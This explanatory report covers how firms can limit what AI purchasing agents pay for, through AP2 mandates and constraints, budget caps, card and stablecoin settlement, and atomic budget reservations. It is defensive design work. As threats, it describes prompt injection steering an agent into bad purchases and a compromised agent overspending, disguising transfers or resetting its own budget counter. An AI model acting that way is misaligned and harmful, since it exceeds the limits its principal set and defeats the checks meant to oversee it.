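# Controlling what AI agents may pay for: spending authorisation, budget caps, escrow and receipts

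## How agent payments work and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone else. When it buys something, it spends the money of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. The payee may be a shop, a firm or another agent. Many shopping assistants only search and fill a basket, and a person still places the order. Spending controls matter most when an agent can pay without a person checking the order first.

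Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) because existing payment systems are built for a human who clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent makes the purchase instead, a shop cannot easily tell whether the customer wanted it or the agent misread its instructions, and it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

Suppose a firm lets a purchasing agent spend up to $1,000 per calendar month, with a limit of $200 per payment, and only to three approved payees. The purchasing agent wants to hire one of them, a translation agent, for a $120 job.

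### Signatures and hashes

Most of the checks on that payment rely on digital signatures and hashes. To sign a document, the signer uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a value from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A hash is a short value that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A program can therefore tie a payment authorisation to one order by including the order's hash in it. A valid signature is evidence of which key signed, but not that the purchase was sensible. If an attacker plants text in a web page that steers the agent into a bad purchase (a prompt injection), the agent's signature on that purchase will still be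 valid.

### The $120 payment, from request to record

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives each party in a purchase a duty to check and a right to refuse. The firm first signs a mandate, which states what the agent may buy or pay. This mandate is "open" because it sets limits in advance instead of naming a finished purchase. An employee approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies it cannot use it without the agent's private key.

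The purchasing agent asks for the translation, and the translation agent either declines the job or replies with a signed order for $120. On the buying side, a careful firm makes its agent submit a spend intent to payment software that the agent does not control. A spend intent is a structured request that gives the payee, amount and purpose. Refusing is easiest at this point because nothing has yet left the firm. The sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples* has no such step, so a firm that wants one has to build or buy it.

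The agent then authorises the purchase by signing two closed mandates, each tied to that purchase alone. One authorises the purchase and goes to the payee, while the other authorises the payment and goes to the paying side. Both contain the hash of the translation agent's signed order, so nobody can attach an approval for $120 to an order for $180. AP2 also calls for the order to be signed using a scheme with a random component, so that outsiders can't work out its contents by hashing likely orders and looking for a match. Only the agent could stop the payment at this point, by refusing to sign, and this is a weak safeguard because AP2's threat model includes the agent as a potential attacker.

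The first outside check comes when the credential is released. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider (the wallet, bank or other party that holds the means of payment). The provider compares the $120 payment with the firm's limits and, if it passes, issues a token, which stands in for the card number and works only within a set scope. The provider may share the mandate with the card network, which makes the same comparison. Either can refuse the payment, but must then send the agent a receipt with the error. AP2 also describes a middle course between approval and refusal, in which the provider or the payee reports an unresolved constraint and a person comes back to approve the finished purchase.

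Before settlement, the final transfer of the money, the translation agent receives the token and the mandates for the order. It checks that the hash matches the order it issued and that the order is within the firm's limits on what the purchasing agent may buy. Its payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this order. Either can refuse the payment, and so can the bank that issued the card, as with any card payment. AP2 requires all the mandate checks to run in deterministic code, even where a language model handles the conversation, so a persuasive message from the purchasing agent should not affect them.

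The weak point is delivery, because no step in AP2 requires anyone to read the translation. The processor signs a payment receipt once it has accepted the payment, and the payee signs a checkout receipt once it has accepted the order. A receipt reporting success is therefore evidence that the firm paid for a translation, but not that the translation is any good. The firm can still reject the work, but unless the money is in escrow, it will have to ask for a refund.

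In the final stage, only the record remains and nobody can refuse anything. The purchasing agent gets both receipts, while the credential provider and any card network involved receive only the one for the payment. If the firm later disputes the job, an investigator collects the mandates and receipts, recomputes the hashes and checks whether they match. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how a dispute then proceeds.

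### Why the means of payment matters

How useful it is to refuse a payment late depends on the payment method. A card payment happens in stages. The payee asks the bank that issued the card to authorise $120, and the bank checks the account and sets the amount aside. The payee collects, or captures, the money later, often when it ships the goods, and the banks settle with each other over the following days. If the payee never captures the money, the hold lapses and the firm pays nothing. Even after capture, the firm can dispute the charge, and its bank may take the money back through a chargeback. For a short translation job, the bank could authorise the payment when the firm places the order, the translator could capture it on delivery, and the firm could dispute it if the file turned out to be empty.

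A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The payer's wallet signs a transfer and the network confirms it. After that, no bank can reverse the payment, though the payee can choose to send the money back. Some issuers can freeze an address, which may stop a thief from spending the tokens but does not by itself return them.

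AP2 distinguishes "pull" methods such as cards, where the payee draws the money, from "push" methods, where the payer sends it. Push methods include digital currencies and instant bank transfers such as Brazil's Pix and India's UPI. With a push payment, the payee receives confirmation that the funds are on their way and then confirms their arrival. The translation agent can still reject a faulty order, but it may already have the $120 by then. Every check that protects the firm therefore has to come before the transfer, unless something holds the money in between.

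Cards are poorly suited to agents' very small payments. Card fees have a fixed part, and OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that reviews the security of blockchain software, puts the minimum at about 30 cents. That is negligible on a $120 job but six times the price of a five-cent data lookup. Chargebacks also suit large purchases better than tiny ones. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that their time limits and evidence rules are meant for purchases made at human speed, with one clear order as evidence. There is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

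### Four separate questions

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists the information a market needs once software can start a payment: who authorised it, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct the event afterwards. For someone setting up controls, these reduce to three questions: may the agent make this payment, has the payee earned it, and what evidence is there afterwards? Gong doesn't list whether there is money left, a fourth question that the firm in the example will face within weeks.

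The same payment can get different answers to these questions. Suppose the purchasing agent orders nine translations in a month at $120 each. Each payment is under the $200 limit and goes to an approved payee, so all nine pass a check that treats each payment separately. Together they total $1,080. To stop the ninth for exceeding the monthly budget, a program has to keep a record of the other eight, because a signed document alone can't track earlier payments.

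Or suppose the first job of the month comes back as machine-generated gibberish. The agent had permission and the budget was almost untouched, so the payment correctly passed both checks, but the firm still wasted $120. Someone or something has to compare the work with what the firm ordered, which is much harder than comparing two numbers. Good records would not have prevented either loss, but they let the firm show what happened when it asks for its money back.

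### The main systems, 2024 to 2026

*The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) dates the building blocks for autonomous payments to 2025, though its list of developments begins in November 2024, when the payment company Stripe released a toolkit that let agents issue and use virtual cards. The card network Mastercard launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced its own suite, Intelligent Commerce, a day later. Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token tied to an individual user, in place of the card number.

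A different approach, x402, appeared in May 2025, developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in 1997 but hardly anyone used. A server answers a request with that code and a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, typically in stablecoins. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) from Stripe and Tempo followed in mid-March 2026. According to Visa, which contributed to it, MPP can settle in ordinary currency as well as on a blockchain. Both protocols mainly move money and do less to establish what the principal wanted.

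AP2 addresses that second problem. Google announced it on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, according to the online book chapter *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added payments with no human present, the kind the $120 example needs. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced both that version and the donation of AP2 to the alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) took AP2 as a starting contribution to a standard, along with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for recording what a user authorised. FIDO's members were still writing that standard in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

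The two camps have since grown closer. The Linux Foundation (2026) opened the x402 Foundation on 14 July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Google. A month earlier, Mastercard had launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). It lets a business set permitted purchases and spending limits, and enforces them at the point of payment.

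Running budgets are less settled. EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework and took comments until 30 September 2026. The draft focuses on cases that a single signed approval handles badly, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, where several companies need to see the same up-to-date record. American Express followed on 13 October with Intent Intelligence, a framework that captures a customer's instructions and makes them available to the card issuer before the agent buys. It had no live integrations then, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

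### How much of this is in use

Blockchain payments are the easiest to count but also the easiest to inflate, since anyone can send money back and forth between their own wallets. After Visa and the data firm Artemis removed the wash trading and test traffic they could identify, x402 had about $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments from its launch to 21 April 2026, and MPP had about $25,000 across some 115,000 payments in its first weeks. The averages are roughly 14 and 22 cents. Visa writes of "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals do not support that. The x402 total, for nearly a year of payments, equals the price of 125,000 translation jobs at $120 each.

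Other counts are much higher. OpenZeppelin cites a report by the crypto firm Keyrock, which counted 176 million blockchain payments by agents from May 2025 to April 2026, worth more than $73 million in total. OpenZeppelin also puts x402 volume at $24 million in a recent 30-day period, more than Visa's adjusted total for the protocol's first eleven months. The periods and definitions differ, but the adjusted figures are the safer guide to real demand. A later Visa and Artemis analysis, reported in The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, put adjusted x402 volume at $19 million and found that only about 4,000 wallets accounted for some 90% of the spending.

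The evidence on card payments comes mostly from pilots. The payment processor Worldline completed live agent purchases in several European markets in the summer of 2026, and agents paid approved invoices from start to finish in a live pilot between Visa and the invoicing company Billtrust, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. The research firm Forrester's argument in late 2025 that agentic payments did not yet exist, because a human still stepped in somewhere, is therefore no longer quite true. The Billtrust pilot is part of Visa's Agentic Ready programme, in which more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets are testing agent payments on their own cards. Visa opened the programme to merchants and payment processors on 18 November with over 140 participants. These figures count companies taking part in tests and don't show how many purchases agents make.

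Mastercard's examples are of similar size. An agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions its user had recorded beforehand, and in a Singapore pilot an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. The Singapore pilot is the closest of these to the firm with its $1,000 a month. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors on the third-quarter call that the market was in its "early days" and that the numbers were not yet significant, though rising every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. His admission probably deserves more weight than the launch announcements, because he has a strong commercial interest in making the numbers sound large. Google's announcement that it was donating AP2 gives no count of AP2 payments.

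Customer reluctance partly explains the slow start. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that payment companies are moving much faster than consumers who hesitate to let agents spend their money. In an August survey by the payments company NMI, which ABC Money cites, 60% of respondents were concerned about overspending and 58% worried that an agent would buy the wrong item.

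## Writing a spending authorisation a machine can check

Payment software can only make simple comparisons, such as an amount with a limit, a payee with a list, or a date with a range. A manager can tell an employee to "buy what the team needs, within reason" and expect sensible results, because the employee can ask colleagues what they need and remember what the firm paid last time. Before a machine can check a purchasing agent's spending against that instruction, the firm has to turn it into simple comparisons, and some of it can't be expressed this way.

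### Who drafts the mandate and who signs it

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. In the example, the purchasing agent is the "shopping agent" and the translation agent is the "merchant". The firm's bank or wallet is the credential provider, and a merchant payment processor handles the payment for the translation agent. The fifth role is the trusted surface, the screen where an employee approves the mandate. One company may play several roles, but it is then responsible for the checks that belong to each. Any role except the trusted surface may use a language model to communicate.

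The purchasing agent drafts the mandate. It works out what the firm wants, by a method AP2 doesn't specify, and sends the draft to the trusted surface. If the agent takes "within reason" to mean $2,000 a payment, it will propose that limit, and the main safeguard is an employee noticing the error. A firm would do better to write a fixed template and let the agent fill in only the task details.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to turn the employee's approval into a signature that others will accept. Under the user-credential model, a bank or another issuer gives the employee a digital credential in advance, and the trusted surface signs the mandate with the credential's key. A payee who trusts the issuer can accept mandates for any agent the employee uses. Under the trusted-agent-provider model, the company that supplies the agent shows the employee the draft and signs with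 its own key. This is easier to set up, but every payee has to decide whether to trust the company, and the company's signature is only indirect evidence that the employee agreed. The company must also keep the agent from using the signing key, because otherwise the agent could approve its own limits.

### Purchases with and without a person present

In AP2's human-present flow, the agent first gets the signed order. The employee then sees that exact order on the trusted surface and signs closed mandates for it, so the agent has nothing left to decide. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

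In the human-not-present flow, the employee gives approval before the agent finds an order. The agent states its interpretation of the request, and the employee confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check and signs open mandates that set the limits. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent that waits for a pair of shoes to fall below $100.

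The credential provider and the payee receive closed mandates in both flows, but they have more to verify when no person is present. They check the signature on the open mandate, find the agent's public key inside it, and use that key to check the agent's signature on the closed mandate. They then test the purchase against each constraint and confirm that any value fixed in the open mandate is unchanged in the closed one.

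### How the payment stays tied to the order

The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the payment mandate covers how it pays. The order's hash links the two closed mandates, appearing as `checkout_hash` in the checkout mandate and `transaction_id` in the payment mandate.

The open mandates can't contain this hash because the employee signs them before any order exists. Instead, the open payment mandate contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, in a constraint called "reference", so a thief can't pair the firm's permission to pay with someone else's permission to shop.

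AP2 leaves catalogues and order messages to other protocols, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the seller to verify its own signature on the order that comes back, then compare the order's number, items and totals with its current records. The extension also notes a contradiction in AP2 0.2, which requires orders to be signed with a random component in one part but accepts any signature scheme in another if the order contains enough unpredictable data. A developer can satisfy both rules by following the stricter one.

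### The ten constraints

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight.

| Constraint | Mandate | What a program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The seller is on the list |
| Line items | Checkout | The order contains the listed products in the listed quantities, and nothing else |
| Allowed payees | Payment | The recipient of the money is on the list |
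| Amount range | Payment | The payment is in the stated currency and between the minimum and maximum |
| Budget | Payment | This payment and earlier ones together stay within a total |
| Agent recurrence | Payment | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the limit |
| Execution date | Payment | The payment date falls within a window |
| Allowed payment instruments | Payment | The agent is using a listed card or account |
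| Allowed payment initiation providers | Payment | A listed company is starting the payment |
| Reference | Payment | The order belongs to the matching open checkout mandate |

A program can check most of these from the documents it is given, but checking budget and recurrence also requires the record of earlier payments.

Developers can add their own constraints. Each needs a unique name, a data format and an exact procedure for deciding whether a purchase passes. A checker that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, so a new constraint is useful only once the relevant payees or credential providers have implemented it.

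### The firm's mandate, line by line

A simplified version of the firm's authorisation for March could look like this. The first nine lines belong to the open payment mandate. The last two belong to the open checkout mandate, which also needs the agent's key and its own expiry.

| Line | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Agent key: the purchasing agent's public key | Anyone who copies the mandate but lacks the matching private key |
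| Expires: end of 31 March | Any use after March |
| Allowed payees: the translation agent, payee B, payee C | Every other recipient, including a cheaper one |
| Amount range: US dollars, maximum 20000 cents | A single payment above $200, or one in another currency |
| Budget: US dollars, maximum 1000.00 | The payment that would take the total above $1,000 |
| Recurrence: on demand | Nothing by itself; it permits repeated use, and the firm can add a maximum number |
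| Execution date: 1 to 31 March | A payment dated outside March |
| Payment instrument: company card ending 4242 | The firm's other cards and accounts |
| Reference: hash of the open checkout mandate | A payment for an order outside that checkout mandate |
| Allowed merchants: the same three sellers | An order from anyone else |
| Line items: one item from a list of product IDs | Other products, and orders for more than one item |

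The $120 translation passes every line if the translation agent sells it under a listed product ID. A $220 translation fails on the amount range, and a $120 job from a fourth translator fails on the payee and merchant lists.

A calendar-month budget is awkward to express in AP2 because the budget constraint has a total but no date on which the total resets. The recurrence constraint offers a monthly frequency, but it requires payments to be about a month apart, so it would block the second translation in March. "On demand" seems to be the right choice, though AP2 doesn't define each frequency. To reset the total, an employee can sign a new mandate every month and let the old one expire. If the employee signs April's mandate early, its execution dates keep the agent from spending April's money in March.

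AP2 treats a payment without an execution date as immediate, but its rule for checking the date doesn't cover a missing one. The firm's software should therefore always fill in the date.

Confusion over units is a more serious risk. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, yet its short example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget constraint doesn't name a unit, and its example is 1000.00. If the firm writes its $1,000 budget as 100000, meaning cents, and the credential provider's software reads that as dollars, the real ceiling is $100,000. The opposite mistake would cut the budget to $10, which is inconvenient but harmless. Before relying on either limit, the firm should confirm the units with its credential provider and try a test payment that ought to fail.

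The line-items constraint works better for goods such as shoes than for services because it matches product IDs. The translation agent therefore has to sell something with a stable ID, such as "translation, up to 1,000 words", instead of pricing each document as a new product. If the firm leaves the constraint out, its own agent can buy anything the translation agent sells for $200 or less, including a subscription the firm didn't request.

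### Wishes that have no field

AP2 has no field for quality, need or good value. The product ID identifies a translation but doesn't specify how good it must be. The mandate doesn't show whether anyone on the team wanted the document translated, or whether a colleague had already paid for the same job. A $200 maximum doesn't ensure good value, because a $190 charge for $40 worth of work passes. The mandate also has no delivery deadline, since the execution date limits only when the agent pays.

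Some of these wishes can be approximated by something a program can measure. For value, the firm could set a maximum price per word. If the order gives the word count, a program can calculate that $120 for 1,000 words is 12 cents a word and compare that with the limit. AP2 has no such constraint, so the firm could either define one and persuade others to support it or, far more easily for a small firm, run the check in its own software before the agent signs. Such measures can mislead, because a strict limit per word favours a translator who pastes the text into a free tool.

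Quality is harder to check because the agent authorises the payment before the translation exists. The mandate can restrict the purchase to sellers whose earlier work was good, but no one can judge the translation itself until it is delivered.

### A valid mandate with no limits

A mandate can pass every signature check and still set no limits. AP2 requires an open mandate to name the agent's key but makes the list of constraints optional. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2 0.2. The sample for human-present purchases builds both mandates without a constraints field, while the sample for human-not-present purchases sets a payee list and an amount range. The tests in AP2's software kit also confirm that an empty list of constraints produces no violations.

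The missing constraints are less dangerous in the human-present sample because a person approves the final order. But if a developer copies that code into a system without that approval, the signatures would verify, the constraint check would report no problems, and the agent could send any amount to any payee as long as the credential provider accepted the payment.

AP2 handles an empty merchant list more safely. If the allowed-merchants constraint is present but the agent reveals no merchant from it, the check fails. Leaving out the constraint removes the restriction on merchants. The firm's trusted surface should therefore refuse to sign an open mandate that lacks a payee list, a maximum amount or an expiry, and the credential provider would be wise to refuse one too. AP2 doesn't require either refusal, so the firm has to ask for these checks or build them.

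### How many payees, and for how long

A short payee list protects the firm more than most other lines do, because an attacker who takes over the agent can pay only the three known businesses. But if all three are busy, the agent has to stop and ask. AP2 has no ready-made middle option such as "any registered translator", so the firm either names its payees or leaves the list out and allows everyone. The firm should also identify payees by more than a name, which another seller could imitate. AP2 defines a payee as an ID, a name and an optional website, but doesn't specify how closely a checker must compare these details.

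AP2 mandates use selective disclosure, which hides the entries in a supplier list behind hashes and lets the agent reveal only the relevant one. The translation agent can confirm that it is on the list without learning who its two rivals are. Price limits are also worth hiding, because a seller who knows about the $200 ceiling may quote $199. AP2 puts these limits in the payment mandate, which is meant for the paying side and the processor. Under UCP, however, the payment mandate passes through the seller's systems inside the payment token, so the firm should check what the seller can read there.

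AP2 recommends the shortest expiry period that still lets the agent finish its task. In its worked example, the purchase of a $199 pair of trainers, the open mandate lasts an hour. The firm's mandate lasts a month, and a thief who gets control of the agent's key on 1 March could try to spend the whole $1,000. A new mandate for each job would limit the loss to one payment of up to $200, but an employee who signs a dozen near-identical requests a month may stop reading them. I expect a monthly mandate to be reasonable at this scale, provided the firm can cancel it quickly. AP2 recommends that shopping agents notify users of purchases and let them manage active mandates, but it doesn't cover managing mandates on separate trusted surfaces.

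### One payment or many

The choice between one-time and recurring mandates also affects how the budget is tracked. AP2's budget constraint counts only payments made under the same open mandate. If an employee signs a separate mandate for each of nine $120 translations, each total starts at zero and no mandate records the full $1,080. One-time mandates limit how much can be lost through each approval, but the firm has to add up the spending itself. A recurring mandate in principle keeps the running total, but it gives the agent access to more money.

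AP2's recurrence constraint is meant to let an agent use a payment mandate repeatedly, and AP2's example allows twelve uses. This appears to clash with another AP2 rule. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. Taken literally, this rule would prevent further use after one successful payment, because a successful payment never produces a rejection.

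The most sensible reading follows the rule's stated purpose, to stop an agent from approving several orders with one permission. AP2's security guidance is worded more narrowly and says the agent must avoid signing "multiple, overlapping" closed mandates under the same open one. On that reading, the purchasing agent can have only one translation order awaiting an answer at a time. If the credential provider rejects the payment, the agent may try another order. If the payment succeeds, the agent must reduce what remains of the open mandate. A one-time mandate then has nothing left, but the firm's recurring mandate has $880 left after the first $120 payment, so the agent may order again.

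When no receipt arrives, the agent can't tell whether the first payment failed or only the receipt was lost, and a second attempt might pay twice. A short expiry on each closed mandate helps by setting a time after which nobody should accept it, but the firm still needs to find out whether the first payment went through. AP2 places the duty to prevent overlapping mandates mainly on the purchasing agent's side, though credential providers, networks and processors may choose to reject overlapping mandates.

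The checkout mandate makes recurring use harder still. It has no recurrence constraint, and AP2 warns that its line-items check can't split one open mandate across several orders, so a mandate for three translations can't cover three orders of one each. The firm's version allows one item per order, so each order could pass by itself, but AP2 doesn't make clear whether the agent may reuse the same open checkout mandate after an order succeeds. A firm should agree on this with its payees and credential provider before relying on a monthly mandate.

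EMVCo's draft framework for card payments addresses the same problem. It proposes shared "Intent Services" that authorised companies could use to register a customer's standing instructions and look them up later, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent with Google on 5 March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) described it as aligned with AP2 but usable with other protocols, and said Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the following months. The specification was still a version 0.1 draft in April.

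Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses three signed layers. The credential provider signs the first, which lasts about a year, identifies the user and names the key on the user's device. The user signs the second with that key, setting the limits and naming the agent's key. When the agent buys something, it signs the third in two parts, the payment details for the card network and the order for the merchant. As in AP2, a shared hash links the two parts.

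The first layer of Verifiable Intent resembles AP2's user-credential model, but it is part of every purchase. The second and third layers serve the same purposes as AP2's open and closed mandates, respectively. The third layer is unnecessary if the user is present and approves the final order.

Mastercard is more specific about time. The user's limits last from 24 hours to 30 days, while the agent's final authorisation lasts about five minutes. The five-minute period suits the translation job because an unanswered payment request soon expires. The 30-day maximum is less convenient for the firm, which would need a second authorisation to cover all 31 days of March.

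The available limits largely match AP2's, covering merchants, line items, payees, amounts, budgets and recurrence. But Mastercard distinguishes fields that a program enforces (amount, payee and merchant) from fields that only describe the purchase (product name, brand, colour and size). If the firm writes "legal translation by a qualified translator" in a description, it may be able to use those words in a later dispute, but they won't stop the payment.

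Louck and colleagues class Verifiable Intent as after-the-fact evidence, which is useful in disputes but does not prevent bad purchases. That is fair for the descriptive fields but seems too harsh for the amount, payee and merchant fields. Mastercard's design checks those when the agent pays, and a failed check can stop the payment.

### What the agent should submit before it pays

The mandate records what the principal allows, and the agent proposes each purchase in a separate spend intent. The firm signs one mandate for March, and the agent submits a new spend intent every time it tries to buy something. The two are separate because the agent shouldn't be able to widen its own permission by describing a purchase differently.

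The names are easy to confuse. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records the user's wishes, so it is closer to a mandate. Press coverage of AP2 0.1 described "Intent", "Cart" and "Payment" mandates, but version 0.2 replaced these with checkout and payment mandates, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a tool that checks agent payments. The old Intent Mandate also held the user's goal, not the agent's request.

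Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, from a small open-source project, describes software that keeps the operator's authorisation separate from the agent's proposal. The operator signs a document listing the actions an agent may take, a spending cap for the task and, optionally, an expiry. A separate signed document contains the agent's proposed actions and the amount. The software refuses the proposal if it includes any action the operator did not allow.

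AP2 doesn't define a spend intent, but the fields in its closed payment mandate are a good basis for one: the payee's ID, the amount and currency, the card or account, the payment date and the hash of the signed order. The firm's software can compare all of these with the mandate or the order. It should look up the limits and the remaining budget itself and ignore any figures the agent gives for them.

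The firm needs a few more fields for its own purposes. A reference to the mandate shows which permission the agent is relying on. A unique request number lets the software recognise a retry, so that a lost reply doesn't cause a second $120 payment. The spend intent should also name the task and the employee who asked for it. Software can then check that the task exists, that it is still open and that nobody has already paid for it, though it can't judge whether the team needs the translation.

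Finally, the spend intent should state what the firm expects to receive. For the $120 job, that might be a German translation of a named 1,000-word document, delivered as an editable file by Friday. Whoever checks the work can then compare it with a specific description written before payment, and the agent or translator will find it harder to redefine the job afterwards.

The best place to check the spend intent is just before signing. AP2 suggests that the agent call a tool whose ordinary code verifies a closed mandate before signing it. If that tool holds the signing key and the language model can't access it, the model can't sign a payment for a $220 translation, however persuasive its request.

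## Enforcing a budget across payments, time and several agents

The firm's $1,000 monthly limit works only if somebody keeps a running total that the agent can't change. A budget can also fail if several parties each keep a different total.

### Where to put the cap

The firm can enforce its cap in six places, which differ in how easily an attacker can bypass them and in what information a check there can use.

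| Place | Can a compromised agent get past it? | What a check can use |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Yes; text planted in a web page may be enough | Whatever text the model has in front of it |
| The agent's runtime (the program that runs the model and its tools) | Yes, if the attacker controls that program or can reach the payment key | The task, the spend intent and the agent's payment history |
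| A wallet's rules or a smart contract | No, unless the rules have a flaw or the agent can change them | Recipient, currency, amount and often a running total, but rarely the order |
| The card issuer | No, for payments on that card | Amount, merchant, type of business and the card's total, but rarely the items |
| The credential provider | No, if the agent has no other way to pay | The payment mandate, the payee, the amount and earlier payments it approved |
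| A prefunded balance | No, because the agent can't spend money that isn't there | Only the amount left |

Stating the $1,000 limit in the agent's prompt is useful because it should reduce wasted requests. But the model may misinterpret the limit, miscount its spending during a long task or follow an attacker's instructions instead.

Code in the agent's runtime can count reliably, but an attacker who takes over the runtime can change the code. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay on blockchains, moves the spending rules, the budget counter and the signing key into a separate process, to which the agent can only send requests. The process reads the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign and ignores the agent's description, so a compromised agent can't pass off a $900 transfer to a stranger as a $120 translation. The counter needs as much protection as the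 key, because an agent that can write to the file holding the total can change $850 back to zero. This protection fails if the agent can reach the signing functions by another route.

The x402 agent from Fireblocks, which provides digital-asset wallets to companies, has no spending cap of its own and sends each payment to Fireblocks for signing. Fireblocks then applies a maximum per payment, an hourly or daily limit and a list of permitted destinations. According to its documentation, these rules hold even if an attacker controls the machine the agent runs on. A firm should test the vendor's claim by attempting a payment that the rules ought to block. Fireblocks also recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so that an attacker with one stolen login cannot raise the limits.

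*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes two more places to set a cap when payments run on a blockchain. A token allowance lets an approved spender move tokens up to a fixed amount. A programmable wallet runs its own checks before each operation and can keep cumulative totals. The standard allowance is a poor fit for the firm because it limits the amount but not the recipient, so an agent with a $1,000 allowance could send all of it to a stranger in one transfer.

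A virtual card is a card number with no physical card, and a firm can create one for a single agent or job. The issuer can refuse any authorisation request that is too large, comes from the wrong merchant or takes the card over its monthly limit. An agent can't raise the limit just by knowing the card number, but it might be able to if it has access to the account that manages the cards. That matters with tools such as the Stripe toolkit of 2024, which let agents issue cards themselves. As with one-time mandates, limiting each card doesn't cap the total, so a firm that uses a new card for each job has to add up the spending itself. In some trades, the final charge can also exceed the authorised amount, as when a restaurant adds a tip.

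A prefunded balance is the simplest cap. Fireblocks calls it a hard ceiling and advises companies to keep it small and top it up on a schedule. The refills then determine how much can be spent. With refills of $250 every Monday, spending can reach $1,250 in a month with five Mondays, which would break a $1,000 cap. A balance that refills automatically whenever it runs low has no monthly ceiling. A prefunded balance also doesn't stop an agent from paying a thief instead of a translator. For the firm, it works best as a backstop behind software that checks the payee and purpose.

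### Who keeps the running total

AP2's budget constraint comes down to one comparison:

amount requested + amounts already approved ≤ maximum

If the agent has spent $850 of its $1,000 budget, the checker approves a $120 translation, which brings the total to $970. It rejects a second one, which would bring the total to $1,090. After each approval, the checker must add the amount to the total.

AP2's definition of the budget constraint doesn't specify whether the credential provider, the card network or the payee's payment processor keeps this total. The processor would struggle to keep it, because it handles only payments to the businesses it serves. Suppose the firm's three payees use different processors and have each received $400. Each processor would count only $400 against the $1,000 budget, although the firm has spent $1,200.

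The credential provider is the natural choice for this firm because the mandate allows only one company card, so every payment under it needs a credential from the same provider. If the firm allowed a second card from another bank, neither bank would see the total, and the firm would need to check its own record before each payment with either card. Until something like EMVCo's proposed shared record exists, the firm should ask its credential provider whether it enforces the budget constraint.

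The firm should also ask what counts towards the total. AP2 refers to the amount "spent" using the mandate, then to amounts from previously closed mandates, and then requires the checker to add each amount after approval. These totals can differ. If the agent signs a closed mandate for $120 and the translation agent rejects the order, the firm has spent nothing, but a checker that counts closed mandates would still deduct $120. The most useful reading is probably to count each payment on approval and restore the money if the payment definitely fails.

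### Two requests at the same moment

A budget check can fail even with a single, correct total if two requests read that total at once. Suppose the agent has spent $850 and asks to pay $120 to the translation agent and $100 to payee B at the same moment. The first check adds $120 to $850, gets $970 and approves. The second also starts from $850, adds $100, gets $950 and approves. Together the two payments bring the total to $1,070, which is over the cap.

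An atomic reservation prevents this. "Atomic" means that the software checks the budget and deducts the amount in one step, which no other request can interrupt. In a database, this can be a single command that subtracts $120 from the remaining budget only if at least $120 remains. The two requests then run one after the other:

1. The remaining budget is $150.
2. The $120 request succeeds and leaves $30.
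3. The $100 request finds only $30 and fails.

If the $100 request arrives first, it leaves $50, so the $120 request fails. The total is $950 in this case and $970 if the $120 request arrives first, but never $1,070.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, gives a similar example in which two $4,000 proposals compete for a remaining $5,000 and only one gets a reservation. Wang reserves the amount in the daily, weekly and monthly budgets in the same step, so a request can't exceed one limit while the software updates another.

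A reservation works only if every request uses the same record. Two servers that each hold a copy showing $150 could together approve more than $150 in payments. Giving each server $75 would prevent this, but then neither could approve a $120 job. A small firm with a few payments a day should use one shared record, even though all payments stop when it is unavailable.

### When to release a reservation

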